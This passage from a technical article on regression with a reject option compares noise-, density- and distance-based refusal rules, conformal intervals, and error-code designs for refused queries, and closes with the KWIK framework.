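| Target acceptance rate | Toxicity: neighbours | Toxicity: forest | Toxicity: SVM | Airfoil: neighbours | Airfoil: forest | Airfoil: SVM |
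|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.29 | 1.34 | 1.38 | 35.40 | 14.40 | 11.81 |
| 80% | 1.98 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 31.13 | 10.26 | 8.27 |
| 50% | 1.51 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 22.42 | 7.22 | 5.15 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.01 | 17.27 | 4.00 | 2.60 |

The actual acceptance rates were within one percentage point of the targets. Refusing more queries reduced the error in every case but one. On the toxicity data, the SVM's error rose when its acceptance rate fell from 50% to 20%. Zaoui and colleagues suspected a poor variance estimate, and the problem went away when a random forest estimated the variance instead.

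Refusal did not make up for a weak predictor. On the airfoil data, the neighbour method still had a larger error after refusing 80% of the queries than the random forest had when it answered all of them.

Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, extend the approach to programs that predict a whole distribution instead of one number. They again fix the refusal rate and include a nearest-neighbour version. Their rule refuses when the entropy of the continuous ranked probability score is high. This entropy is half the expected absolute difference between two independent draws from the distribution.

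### Why a noise estimate fails far from the data

Both rules estimate the spread from the neighbours' values, and the queries at 9 and 1000 have the same neighbours. If the predicted distribution consists of the three neighbours' values, the entropy is 8 at both queries. The variance estimate of Zaoui and colleagues is 112 at both (own calculations).

The rule fails more seriously on the other side of the data. With k = 3, σ̂² is 1.22 for every query below 1.5, 0.44 between 1.5 and 8.5, and 112 above 8.5. If queries normally fall evenly between 0 and 10 and the user sets a refusal rate of 15%, the program refuses every query above 8.5 and answers every query below it. At x = −1000 it answers 1.67, when the true value is 1,000,000 (own calculations).

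Other variance estimates can make a distant query look safer than an ordinary one. A common alternative to k neighbours is a kernel average, which weights every record by a function (the kernel) of its distance from the query divided by a bandwidth h. With a Gaussian kernel and h = 1, the estimated variance is 233 at x = 9 but 0.01 at x = 20 (own calculations). Far from the data, nearly all the weight falls on the nearest record, so the estimated variance is close to zero.

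### Testing whether the noise is low enough

Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, address this weakness by taking the uncertainty of the variance estimate into account. Their program presumes that the noise is too high, σ²(x) ≥ λ, and answers only if the records give enough evidence against that presumption. They use kernel averages with weights ωᵢ = K((x − xᵢ)/h)/Σ K((x − xⱼ)/h), and estimate

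- the function: f̂(x) = Σ ωᵢyᵢ,
- the noise variance: σ̂²(x) = Σ ωᵢyᵢ² − f̂(x)², and
- the density of records: p̂(x) = Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h) / (nh^d).

With many records near x, the error in σ̂²(x) is approximately normal, with variance 2σ⁴(x)‖K‖²/(nh^d p(x)), where p is the true density and ‖K‖² is the integral of K². The estimate is therefore less certain where records are sparse. This leads to the test

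σ̂²(x) ≤ λ(1 − z‖K‖√(2/(nh^d p̂(x)))).

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability β (1.64 for β = 5%). If the noise is too high and there are enough records nearby, the program wrongly answers with probability at most about β.

The full algorithm is:

1. Compute p̂(x) and σ̂²(x).
2. Refuse if p̂(x) is below 4a/(nh^d), where a is a lower limit on the kernel's height near its centre.
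3. Otherwise, answer if the test holds and refuse if it fails.

The formula is simpler for a kernel that gives equal weight to all records within distance h and none to the rest. If c records lie within h of the query, the test becomes σ̂²(x) ≤ λ(1 − z√(2/c)), and the density floor in step 2 requires c ≥ 4 (own derivation). At β = 5%, the estimated variance must be below these shares of λ:

| Records within h | Highest σ̂² for an answer |
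|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | always refuse |
| 6 | 0.05λ |
| 20 | 0.48λ |
| 100 | 0.77λ |
| 1,000 | 0.93λ |

The test therefore also refuses a query if its sixth-nearest record is farther away than h. This works only with a fixed bandwidth, because if the program always used the k nearest records, c would equal k everywhere and the requirement would never tighten.

When β = 50%, z is 0 and the test only compares σ̂² with λ. Noskov and colleagues call this the plug-in rule and use it as their baseline.

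The test concerns only the noise, not the error in f̂. The density requirement limits that error indirectly, because an answered query must have records nearby. But this variance estimate counts any slope within the bandwidth as noise, so the program may refuse where the function is merely steep. In the running example, seven records lie within 3 units of x = 5, and their values have a variance of 412 although they contain no noise (own calculation).

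Noskov and colleagues also bound how much worse the method does than the ideal rule. Where the noise is too high, this gap can shrink exponentially as records accumulate. Where the noise is acceptable, it shrinks more slowly, because the method needs many records before it can rule out high noise. Their simulations fit this pattern, since with few records the method refused many queries that it should have answered. The bounds apply only where records are dense enough and the query is not too close to the edge of the data. Beyond the edge, the only protection is the density requirement.

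### Experiments with shifted data

Noskov and colleagues split the airfoil data by one feature, the angle of attack, to obtain queries in sparse regions. They put the 70% of records with the lowest angles in the training set and the rest in the test set, then moved a random 20% of each set into the other. About 63% of the test queries therefore had angles from the highest 30%, compared with 10% of the training records (own calculation).

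They varied λ from 0 to 50 and recorded the acceptance rate and the mean squared error on the queries answered. At the same acceptance rate, a smaller β gave a smaller error, so demanding more evidence improved the choice of which queries to answer. When they split the data by other features, the acceptance rate depended on λ in much the same way, but the error varied greatly.

The method could not reach high acceptance rates, however large λ was. Raising λ allows more noise, but the right-hand side of the test is zero or negative wherever

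p̂(x) ≤ 2z²‖K‖²/(nh^d),

and multiplying it by a larger λ does not change that. The highest possible acceptance rate is thus the share of queries in regions dense enough to pass. This departs from the cost model, in which a program should answer everything if refusals are expensive enough. For a program that must recognise queries outside its data, the departure is an advantage.

The second dataset, CPU-small, has 8,192 records and 12 features. Noskov and colleagues split it the same way, then ran the method on the original features and on the outputs of the last 50-neuron layer of a neural network. The learned features gave a much lower error even without refusals. The test also clearly outperformed the plug-in rule on these features.

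With the learned features, however, the estimated densities spanned so many orders of magnitude that Noskov and colleagues set z directly, to values between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰. Even the largest value puts β within 10⁻¹⁰ of 50% (own calculation). β then no longer works as a significance level, and z is in effect a density cut-off that the user has to tune.

### Refusing for lack of data

Franc and Paplham separate the two reasons for refusal by penalising the program for its regret instead of its squared error. Regret is the extra error compared with a predictor that knows the true function. Noise affects both predictors equally, so it cancels. The best rule refuses when the expected regret exceeds δ, the fixed penalty for refusing.

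They calculate this expectation with a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior distribution over possible functions and updates it with the records. For squared error, the expected total error splits into

T(x) = A(x) + E(x),

where A is the expected noise variance and E is the variance of f(x) across the functions that remain plausible. E is the expected regret. For a straight-line model, E grows with the square of the distance once the query is far from the data, so the rule refuses distant queries however little noise there is.

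In a simulation with cubic functions, Franc and Paplham compared refusing by E, by T and by an estimate of the noise alone. Over 3,000 trials at each dataset size, refusing by E gave the lowest regret. Refusing by T did almost as well with few records, because T then came mostly from lack of data. With many records, T was mostly noise, so the results of refusing by T approached those of refusing by noise alone. The setup favoured E, because they measured the quantity that their rule minimises and drew the functions from the prior that the model assumed. A neighbour average has no such prior, so a program would need a substitute for E, such as L²D² or a plain distance score.

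Whether to use regret or total error depends on what happens after a refusal. If the program passes the query to an expert who cannot predict the noise either, refusing because of noise gains nothing, so regret is the better measure. If someone takes a new measurement instead, refusing also avoids the error from noise, so total error is the better measure.

### Answering with a wider interval

Instead of refusing, a program can return an interval and let its width show the uncertainty. Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman (2011), in *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours*, construct such intervals from conformal p-values, but with prediction errors as the scores. In the simpler version, the program computes the errors |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| on n calibration records that it does not use as neighbours. For a chosen error rate δ, the interval is

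ŷ(q) ± the mth largest calibration error,

where m is δ(n + 1) rounded down. If the query and the records are independent draws from one distribution, the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

Their other version needs no separate calibration set. It tries every possible value v for the query, adds the pair (q, v) to the records, and keeps v if the new pair's error is not unusually large compared with the records' errors. Each error has the form |aᵢ + bᵢv|, so the p-value changes at only finitely many values of v, and the program can find all acceptable values exactly.

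In the simpler version, these intervals have the same width for every query, including one at x = 1000. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore divide each error by a measure of how hard the record is to predict, using the distance to its neighbours, the spread of their values, or both. The intervals are then wider for harder queries, though in their experiments they were generally much narrower overall.

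Scaling intervals by distance helps, but they can still miss the true value at distant queries. In the running example, the largest ratio of error to mean neighbour distance between 0 and 10 is 18.3, at x = 10. An interval based on this ratio runs from −120 to 283 at x = 20, where the true value is 400. At x = 1000, its upper end is about 18,250, far below the true value of 1,000,000 (own calculations).

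The guarantee does not cover such queries. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains why with two groups of inputs, an easy group with small errors and a hard group with large ones. If easy inputs are more common among the calibration records than among the queries, the intervals are too narrow. In an extreme case, 95% of the calibration records are easy and every query is hard. A 90% interval then reflects only the easy group's errors and may never contain the true value.

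*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration records that resemble the new queries. The weight at x is the queries' density there divided by the calibration records' density. The user must know this ratio or estimate it accurately from many unlabelled queries. The relation between inputs and values must also stay the same. The theorem further requires that queries fall only where calibration records could also fall, as *KMM-CP* (2026) explains. Chen and Shah's theorem has the same requirement.

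When the density ratio is finite but very large, the weighted method can in effect refuse to answer. It sets the query's own score to infinity, so the interval is the whole number line whenever the query has more than a fraction δ of the total weight.

### Judging a regressor that refuses

A single error figure is not enough to judge a program that can refuse, because it could reduce its error by answering only the easiest queries. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) uses the two standard measures: the share of queries answered and the average loss on those queries. Plotting one against the other gives an error–acceptance curve:

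1. Sort the test queries by refusal score, from safest to most suspicious.
2. For each j, answer the first j queries and compute their mean squared error.
3. Plot this error against the acceptance rate, j divided by the number of test queries.

When error is plotted against acceptance rate, a lower curve is better, and the area under it summarises performance across all acceptance rates. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes two ways to choose a point on the curve: fix the acceptance rate and minimise the error, or fix the error and maximise the acceptance rate. Franc and Paplham plot regret instead of error. This requires knowing the true function, so it is possible in a simulation but not with real data.

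Hendrickx and colleagues point out that the test set must contain examples of the kind of rejection under study. Without distant queries, a noise rule can look excellent and a distance rule useless. Suppose half of all ordinary queries have a noise variance of 1 and the other half 9, and the estimates are otherwise perfect. Then suppose that 10% of queries are distant, with a squared error of 400 each, and that their neighbours lie in the quiet region. The results are (own calculations):

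| Rule | Answered, no distant queries | Error | Answered, 10% distant | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 5 | 100% | 44.5 |
| Refuse noisy queries | 50% | 1 | 55% | 73.5 |
| Refuse distant queries | 100% | 5 | 90% | 5 |
| Refuse both | 50% | 1 | 45% | 1 |

On the first test set, the noise rule cuts the error by 80% and the distance rule has no effect. On the second, the noise rule gives a higher error than answering every query, because it refuses ordinary queries and answers all the distant ones.

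Zaoui and colleagues computed their curves on test sets without a deliberate shift, so the curves show how well the rule handles noise but not distance. A shifted split like the one Noskov and colleagues used tests both. Their errors depended heavily on which feature they shifted, so an evaluation should include several shifts and report the errors on ordinary and distant queries separately.

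## Returning an error code instead of an estimate

When a query fails a test, the program still has to return something to the code that called it. That code may add the result to a total, compare it with a limit or store it, often without checking it first. A refusal should therefore be hard to mistake for an estimate.

### Five ways to return a refusal

Suppose a caller requests estimates at x = 2, 5, 9 and 20 in the running example and averages the results. The program answers the first three queries with 4.67, 25.67 and 81.67 and refuses the fourth. The true average is 127.5, because the true value at 20 is 400. The caller's average depends on how the program returns the refusal (own calculations):

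| Design | Result at x = 20 | Caller's average |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 81.67 | 48.42 |
| In-range default (the mean recorded value) | 35 | 36.75 |
| Out-of-range number | −9999 | −2,471.75 |
| Not-a-number (NaN) | NaN | NaN, or 37.33 if the averaging function skips NaN |
| Exception | an error that halts the program | none |
| Typed result | a refusal with its reason | none, because the addition fails |

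The in-range default is the worst of the five designs because the average looks plausible and nobody can later tell which of the four results was a refusal.

An out-of-range number is safer when the program averages neighbours, because the average always lies within the range of the recorded values. In the running example, −9999 therefore cannot be an estimate. It could be one if the program fitted a local line, or if the values were profits and losses. The average in the table is obviously wrong only because one result in four is a refusal. If 10,000 results include a single −9999 and the rest average 35, the overall average falls to 34, which few people would question.

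A regressor can refuse a query by returning NaN, a special floating-point value. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so someone will usually notice the refusal in the total. But some data tools skip NaN when they average, and every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with NaN is false. A caller that raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds a limit will therefore not raise one after a refusal. The caller also can't tell from NaN why the regressor refused.

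An exception is hard to overlook, but if one bad query raises one, the caller can lose a whole batch of good estimates. Programmers sometimes respond by catching every exception and substituting 0, which is again a default within the range of valid estimates.

A typed result is either an estimate containing a number or a refusal containing a reason. It implements Hendrickx and colleagues' choice between a prediction and the symbol ∅. The program should wrap its estimates as well as its refusals. If estimates were plain numbers, code that treats every result as a number could pass its tests and then break at the first refusal. If both are wrapped, that code fails on the first query, and in many statically typed languages the compiler catches the mistake before the program runs.

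The typed result is the best default. For large numerical batches, a practical substitute is an array of estimates with NaN for each refused query, plus a second array of reason codes.

### Two defaults that look like data

*Model Selection with Graphical Neighbour Information* (2019) defines a fixed-radius regressor that returns 0 when it finds no record within the radius. The paper scales every variable to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so 0 is the average value. In the running example, converting each of these zeros back to the original units would give 35, which is close to the genuine estimate of 36.67 at x = 6.

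The paper lists an empty neighbourhood among the known cases where this kind of regression performs poorly. It uses the regression to score how well a graph of dependencies fits a dataset. Defaulting to 0 is reasonable there, because a variable with no neighbours in the graph is presumed unrelated to the others, so its average is a sensible prediction. In a program that answers queries, returning 0 would make a refusal look like an estimate.

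In 2016 the journalist Kashmir Hill documented what can happen when people mistake a default for data. MaxMind sells estimates of where internet addresses are. When it knew only that an address was in the United States, it returned latitude 38 and longitude −97, a point near the middle of the country that was on a farm in Kansas. More than 600 million addresses shared that point. For years, police officers and angry strangers came to the farm looking for stolen devices, fraudsters and missing people. MaxMind responded by moving its defaults into bodies of water. A person looking at a map will probably notice a location in a lake, but a program will still treat it as an ordinary location.

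### What scikit-learn and SciPy return

scikit-learn's k-nearest regressor never refuses, but its fixed-radius regressor can. According to the source code of version 1.2.1 by Vanderplas, Pedregosa and colleagues, in *_regression.py*, the fixed-radius version returns NaN for a query without neighbours and issues a warning. The documentation page for scikit-learn's *RadiusNeighborsRegressor* does not mention this case. Rubix ML's *Radius Neighbors Regressor*, from a library for the PHP language, has the same behaviour and documents it.

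The NaN in scikit-learn can disappear if the recorded values are stored as integers. The code converts the NaN to the same data type as those values, and integer types have no NaN. The result is typically −9,223,372,036,854,775,808 on Intel-type processors and 0 on ARM processors. Because the results then contain no NaN, the library does not issue its warning (own reading of the code). The values in the running example are whole numbers, so with a radius of 0.4 the query at 4.5 could return 0, which is also the true value at x = 0. Storing the values as floating-point numbers preserves the NaN.

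Scikit-learn's radius classifier offers three of the five designs through one setting. By default, it raises an exception if even one query has no neighbours. The user can instead have it return the most frequent label, which is an in-range default, or a label they supply to mark such queries.

The behaviour of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, also varies from function to function. Its *griddata* function, which interpolates between scattered points, returns NaN by default outside the convex hull of the data, but according to its documentation this setting has no effect for the "nearest" method. At x = 1000 in the running example, the linear method therefore returns NaN and the nearest method returns 100. In a gap inside the hull, both return a number.

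For data on a regular grid, SciPy's interpolator raises an exception by default for queries outside the grid. If the user turns the exception off, it returns NaN or a value the user chooses. Setting that value to "None" makes it extrapolate, although a reader might expect "None" to mean that it returns no value.

### The whole procedure

The following pseudocode combines the tests from the earlier sections. It averages k neighbours but uses m neighbours for the angle test, which needs more.

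```
answer(query):
    # 1. Validate
    if the number of features is wrong, or any feature is
       missing, infinite, NaN or a known placeholder:
        return Refusal(MALFORMED, feature, value received)

    # 2. Scale, using constants computed from the records
    q = (query - centre) / spread

    # 3. Find neighbours
    near = the m records nearest to q, closest first
    D = mean distance from q to the first k of them

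    # 4. Distance test
    if not (D <= distance_cutoff):
        return Refusal(TOO_FAR, D, distance_cutoff, near[1])

    # 5. Angle test, skipping any record located exactly at q
    R = resultant length of the directions from q to near
    if not (R <= angle_cutoff):
        return Refusal(ONE_SIDED, R, angle_cutoff, mean direction)

    # 6. Noise test
    S = noise variance estimated from the first k neighbours
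    if not (S <= noise_cutoff):
        return Refusal(TOO_NOISY, S, noise_cutoff, their values)

    # 7. Estimate
    return Estimate(mean value of the first k neighbours, D, R, S)
```

Each test refuses the query unless the score is within the cut-off. This ensures that a NaN score leads to refusal, for instance when step 1 missed an invalid feature. Every ordered comparison with NaN is false, so a test that refused only when the score exceeded the cut-off would accept the query.

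Step 1 should check the records as well as the query for placeholders such as −9999. Adding one record at x = −9999 to the running example would multiply the standard deviation by more than 800, so all ordinary queries and records would look almost identical after scaling (own calculation).

In the running example, let k = 3 and m = 5. Set the cut-offs at 2 for the mean distance, which is the largest leave-one-out score of any record, 0.9 for the resultant length, and 400 for the noise variance. To keep the distances readable, leave x unscaled. The program then returns (own calculations):

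| Query | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | estimate, 81.67 | mean distance 0.67, resultant length 0.5, noise variance 112 |
| 10.5 | one-sided | resultant length 1, all five neighbours are below the query |
| 20 | too far | mean distance 11, nearest record at 10 |
| 5, without the records at 4, 5 and 6 | too far | mean distance 2.33, nearest records at 3 and 7 |
| 9, with the faulty readings 20, 81 and 160 | too noisy | noise variance 2,088 |
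| no value supplied | malformed | x is missing |

At 10.5 the neighbours are close enough to pass the distance test, but the estimate would have been 81.67 and the true value is 110.25. The angle test catches this error, though it also rejects some ordinary queries near the edge.

When a query fails more than one test, the order of the tests determines which reason the caller sees. The query at 20, for example, is both too far from the data and one-sided. The distance test should come before the noise test, because otherwise the program could report "too noisy" for a query where it has no data.

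This order also fits Hendrickx and colleagues' distinction between separated and dependent rejectors. A separated rejector filters queries before they reach the predictor. It works with any predictor and makes the reason for a refusal clear, but it usually detects only novelty. A dependent rejector also uses the predictor's output, so it can detect ambiguity. Steps 4 and 5 form a separated rejector, since they use no recorded values. Step 6 needs those values and the estimates based on them.

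### What each code should contain

A bare code gives the caller little to act on. Each refusal should also include the evidence behind it:

| Code | Evidence | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | the feature, the value received and the value expected | correct the input and resubmit it |
| Too far | the score, the cut-off, the nearest record and the features that differ most | run an exact model, or collect records near the query |
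| One-sided | the resultant length and the direction of the neighbours | collect records on the opposite side |
| Too noisy | the estimated noise and the neighbours' values | measure directly, or look for a missing feature |

For Euclidean distance, finding the features that differ most takes one line of arithmetic, because the squared distance is a sum with one term per feature. After scaling, the home with eight bedrooms in the earlier example is closest to the record with 120 square metres and four bedrooms. The difference in bedrooms accounts for 95% of the squared distance between them (own calculation). The program can therefore report that the home has eight bedrooms and that no record has more than four. A person can then quickly tell whether the home is really that large or the number is a typing error.

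Merging the distance and angle scores into one before calibration, as recommended in the section on cut-offs, leaves one test with one cut-off. The program can still keep the two error codes by returning the code for whichever score was larger.

### What the caller can do after a refusal

Engineers often already have a slower exact method. Lacasa and colleagues describe fast models that replace wind-tunnel experiments and numerical simulations, so a caller can still run the simulation for refused queries. If a simulation takes an hour, a neighbour estimate takes almost no time, and the program refuses 5% of queries, the average time is three minutes per query, 20 times faster than simulating everything. If it refuses 25%, it is only four times faster.

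When no exact method exists, the caller can ask a person. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that this still saves time if people handle only a small share of the cases.

When there is no time to ask, the caller can act conservatively. For the aircraft panels, that could mean treating a refused panel as one that might fail. The calling code should make this choice, not the regressor, because what counts as conservative depends on the use. For example, a high estimate of a house's price is safe for a buyer planning a budget but risky for a bank lending against the house. If the regressor returned 0, the reserve factor for extreme risk, engineers could not tell the refused panels from those it predicted would fail.

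The caller can also obtain the true value and store it as a new record, but one record is often not enough. After the caller adds the record at 20 with the value 400, a query at 20 has neighbours at 20, 10 and 9. Their mean distance is 7, still above the cut-off of 2, so the program rightly refuses until it has more records nearby. The user should recompute the scaling and the cut-offs after adding records.

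Repeating the query with a larger radius until some record falls inside it is not a valid fallback, because it turns a fixed-radius regressor into a nearest-neighbour regressor without a distance limit and removes the protection the radius gave.

### How dropped refusals bias an average

Callers often discard refused cases and summarise the rest. This biases the summary whenever the refused cases differ from the others, and the method refuses cases because they are unusual.

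Suppose a city has 1,000 homes. The program values 900 ordinary ones correctly, at an average of 300,000 euros, and refuses 100 unusual ones that are worth 1.2 million on average. The average of the answered cases is 300,000, while the true average is 390,000. The total is further off, at 270 million instead of 390 million. In general, if a share r of cases is refused, and A and B are the average true values of the answered and refused cases, then dropping the refusals shifts the average by

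A − [(1 − r)A + rB] = r(A − B).

Here the bias is 0.1 × (300,000 − 1,200,000) = −90,000. Filling the refused positions with the average of the answered ones leaves the average unchanged, so it does not reduce the bias.

If the caller knows upper and lower limits for the refused values, it can report a range for the average. If every refused home is worth between 0 and 2 million, the city's true average lies between 270,000 and 470,000. A better remedy is to have an expert value a random sample of the refused homes. If the values of the refused homes have a standard deviation of 300,000, a sample of 20 estimates the city's average with a standard error of about 6,700 (own calculations). The sample must be random because the refused homes that are easiest to value may be the least unusual.

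The same selection can affect the records. If the user collects true values only for answered queries, nearly all new records fall inside the covered region, and the program keeps refusing the same kinds of home.

### The refusal rate as an alarm

The share of queries the program refuses is also an easy way to check whether the queries still resemble the records. If the distance cut-off is expected to refuse 5% of ordinary queries, a batch of 1,000 should contain about 50 refusals. The number varies randomly between batches, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 80 refusals would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number.

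That calculation treats the 5% as exact, but a cut-off estimated from a finite calibration set has its own error. When this error is included, 80 refusals are only about 1.8 standard deviations above expectation with 199 calibration scores, and about 3.5 with 1,999 (own calculations). A user with few calibration records should therefore compare the refusal rate with the rate from a period when the program was known to work well.

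Counting each error code separately helps to find the cause of refusals. A jump in malformed queries suggests a fault in the software or sensor that supplies them. A slow rise in "too far" codes suggests conditions have changed, as in Hsieh's river data. A sudden fall in refusals can also be a bad sign. If another program starts filling in missing features with their averages, the incomplete queries move towards the centre of the data and pass the distance test.

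The alarm cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and values. If all house prices rise by 20% while the homes stay the same, the refusal rate does not change, but every estimate is too low. Detecting this requires current true values for a sample of the answered queries.

### "I don't know" as a formal output

A program could satisfy every rule so far by refusing all queries. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, rule this out by limiting the number of refusals. Their framework, called KWIK after the title, treats "I don't know", written ⊥, as one of the permitted outputs. The learner knows a class of possible functions, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. An adversary picks the true function from the class, and then the following steps repeat:

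1. The adversary chooses an input x.
2. The learner returns either a number or ⊥.
3. If it returns a number, that number must be within ε of the true value. A single larger error makes the whole run a failure.
4. If it returns ⊥, it observes the true value, possibly with noise, and can learn from it.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of times the learner returns ⊥ must stay below a bound B(ε, δ), however long the run lasts.

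The bound on refusals depends on the class of functions. The simplest algorithm memorises every value it has seen and returns ⊥ for any other input, so with exact values its bound is the number of possible inputs. For linear functions of d features, again with exact values, d refusals are enough, because each refused input is linearly independent of the inputs already seen, and at most d inputs can be linearly independent. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent moving through a network, where the cost of each step is a weighted sum of three known features with unknown weights. The agent has seen that (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and (1, 0, 0) costs 1, so it can deduce that (0, 1, 1) costs 3 − 1 = 2. It cannot deduce the cost of (0, 0, 1), which is not a combination of the two known inputs, so it returns ⊥.

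An agent that guesses the weights can settle on a worse route. In the same example, setting every weight to 1 fits all the observations but predicts a cost of 14 for a route that really costs 12. The agent would then keep taking a familiar route that costs 13 and never correct its estimate. The KWIK learner reports which cost it can't predict, so the agent can try the unfamiliar route and observe its cost.

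Noise raises the number of refusals. If a learner must estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within ε, with at most a δ chance of failure, the bound on refusals is (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ), or 738 for ε = δ = 0.05 (own calculation). After that it no longer needs to refuse, because it only has to predict the probability of heads, not the next toss.

Forbidding errors can also force a learner to refuse many queries. For rules that require several of n yes-or-no features to hold at once, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need a number of refusals that grows like 2^(n/2), or about a million for n = 40.

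Nearest-neighbour regression fits the framework if the values are exact and the user knows the steepest slope L. If the nearest record is within ε/L of the query, the program answers with that record's value, and the error is at most ε. Otherwise it returns ⊥, observes the true value and stores it. Every refused query is therefore more than ε/L from every earlier refused query, and a bounded space can hold only a finite number of such points. For inputs between 0 and 10, with L = 20 and ε = 40, the program refuses at most five times, even if it starts with no records.

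With ten features that each range from 0 to 10, an adversary can force at least 5¹⁰ refusals, or nearly ten million, by choosing queries on a grid with a spacing of 2.5. If the inputs have no limits, the number of refusals has no bound, because the adversary can always choose a query farther out (own derivation).
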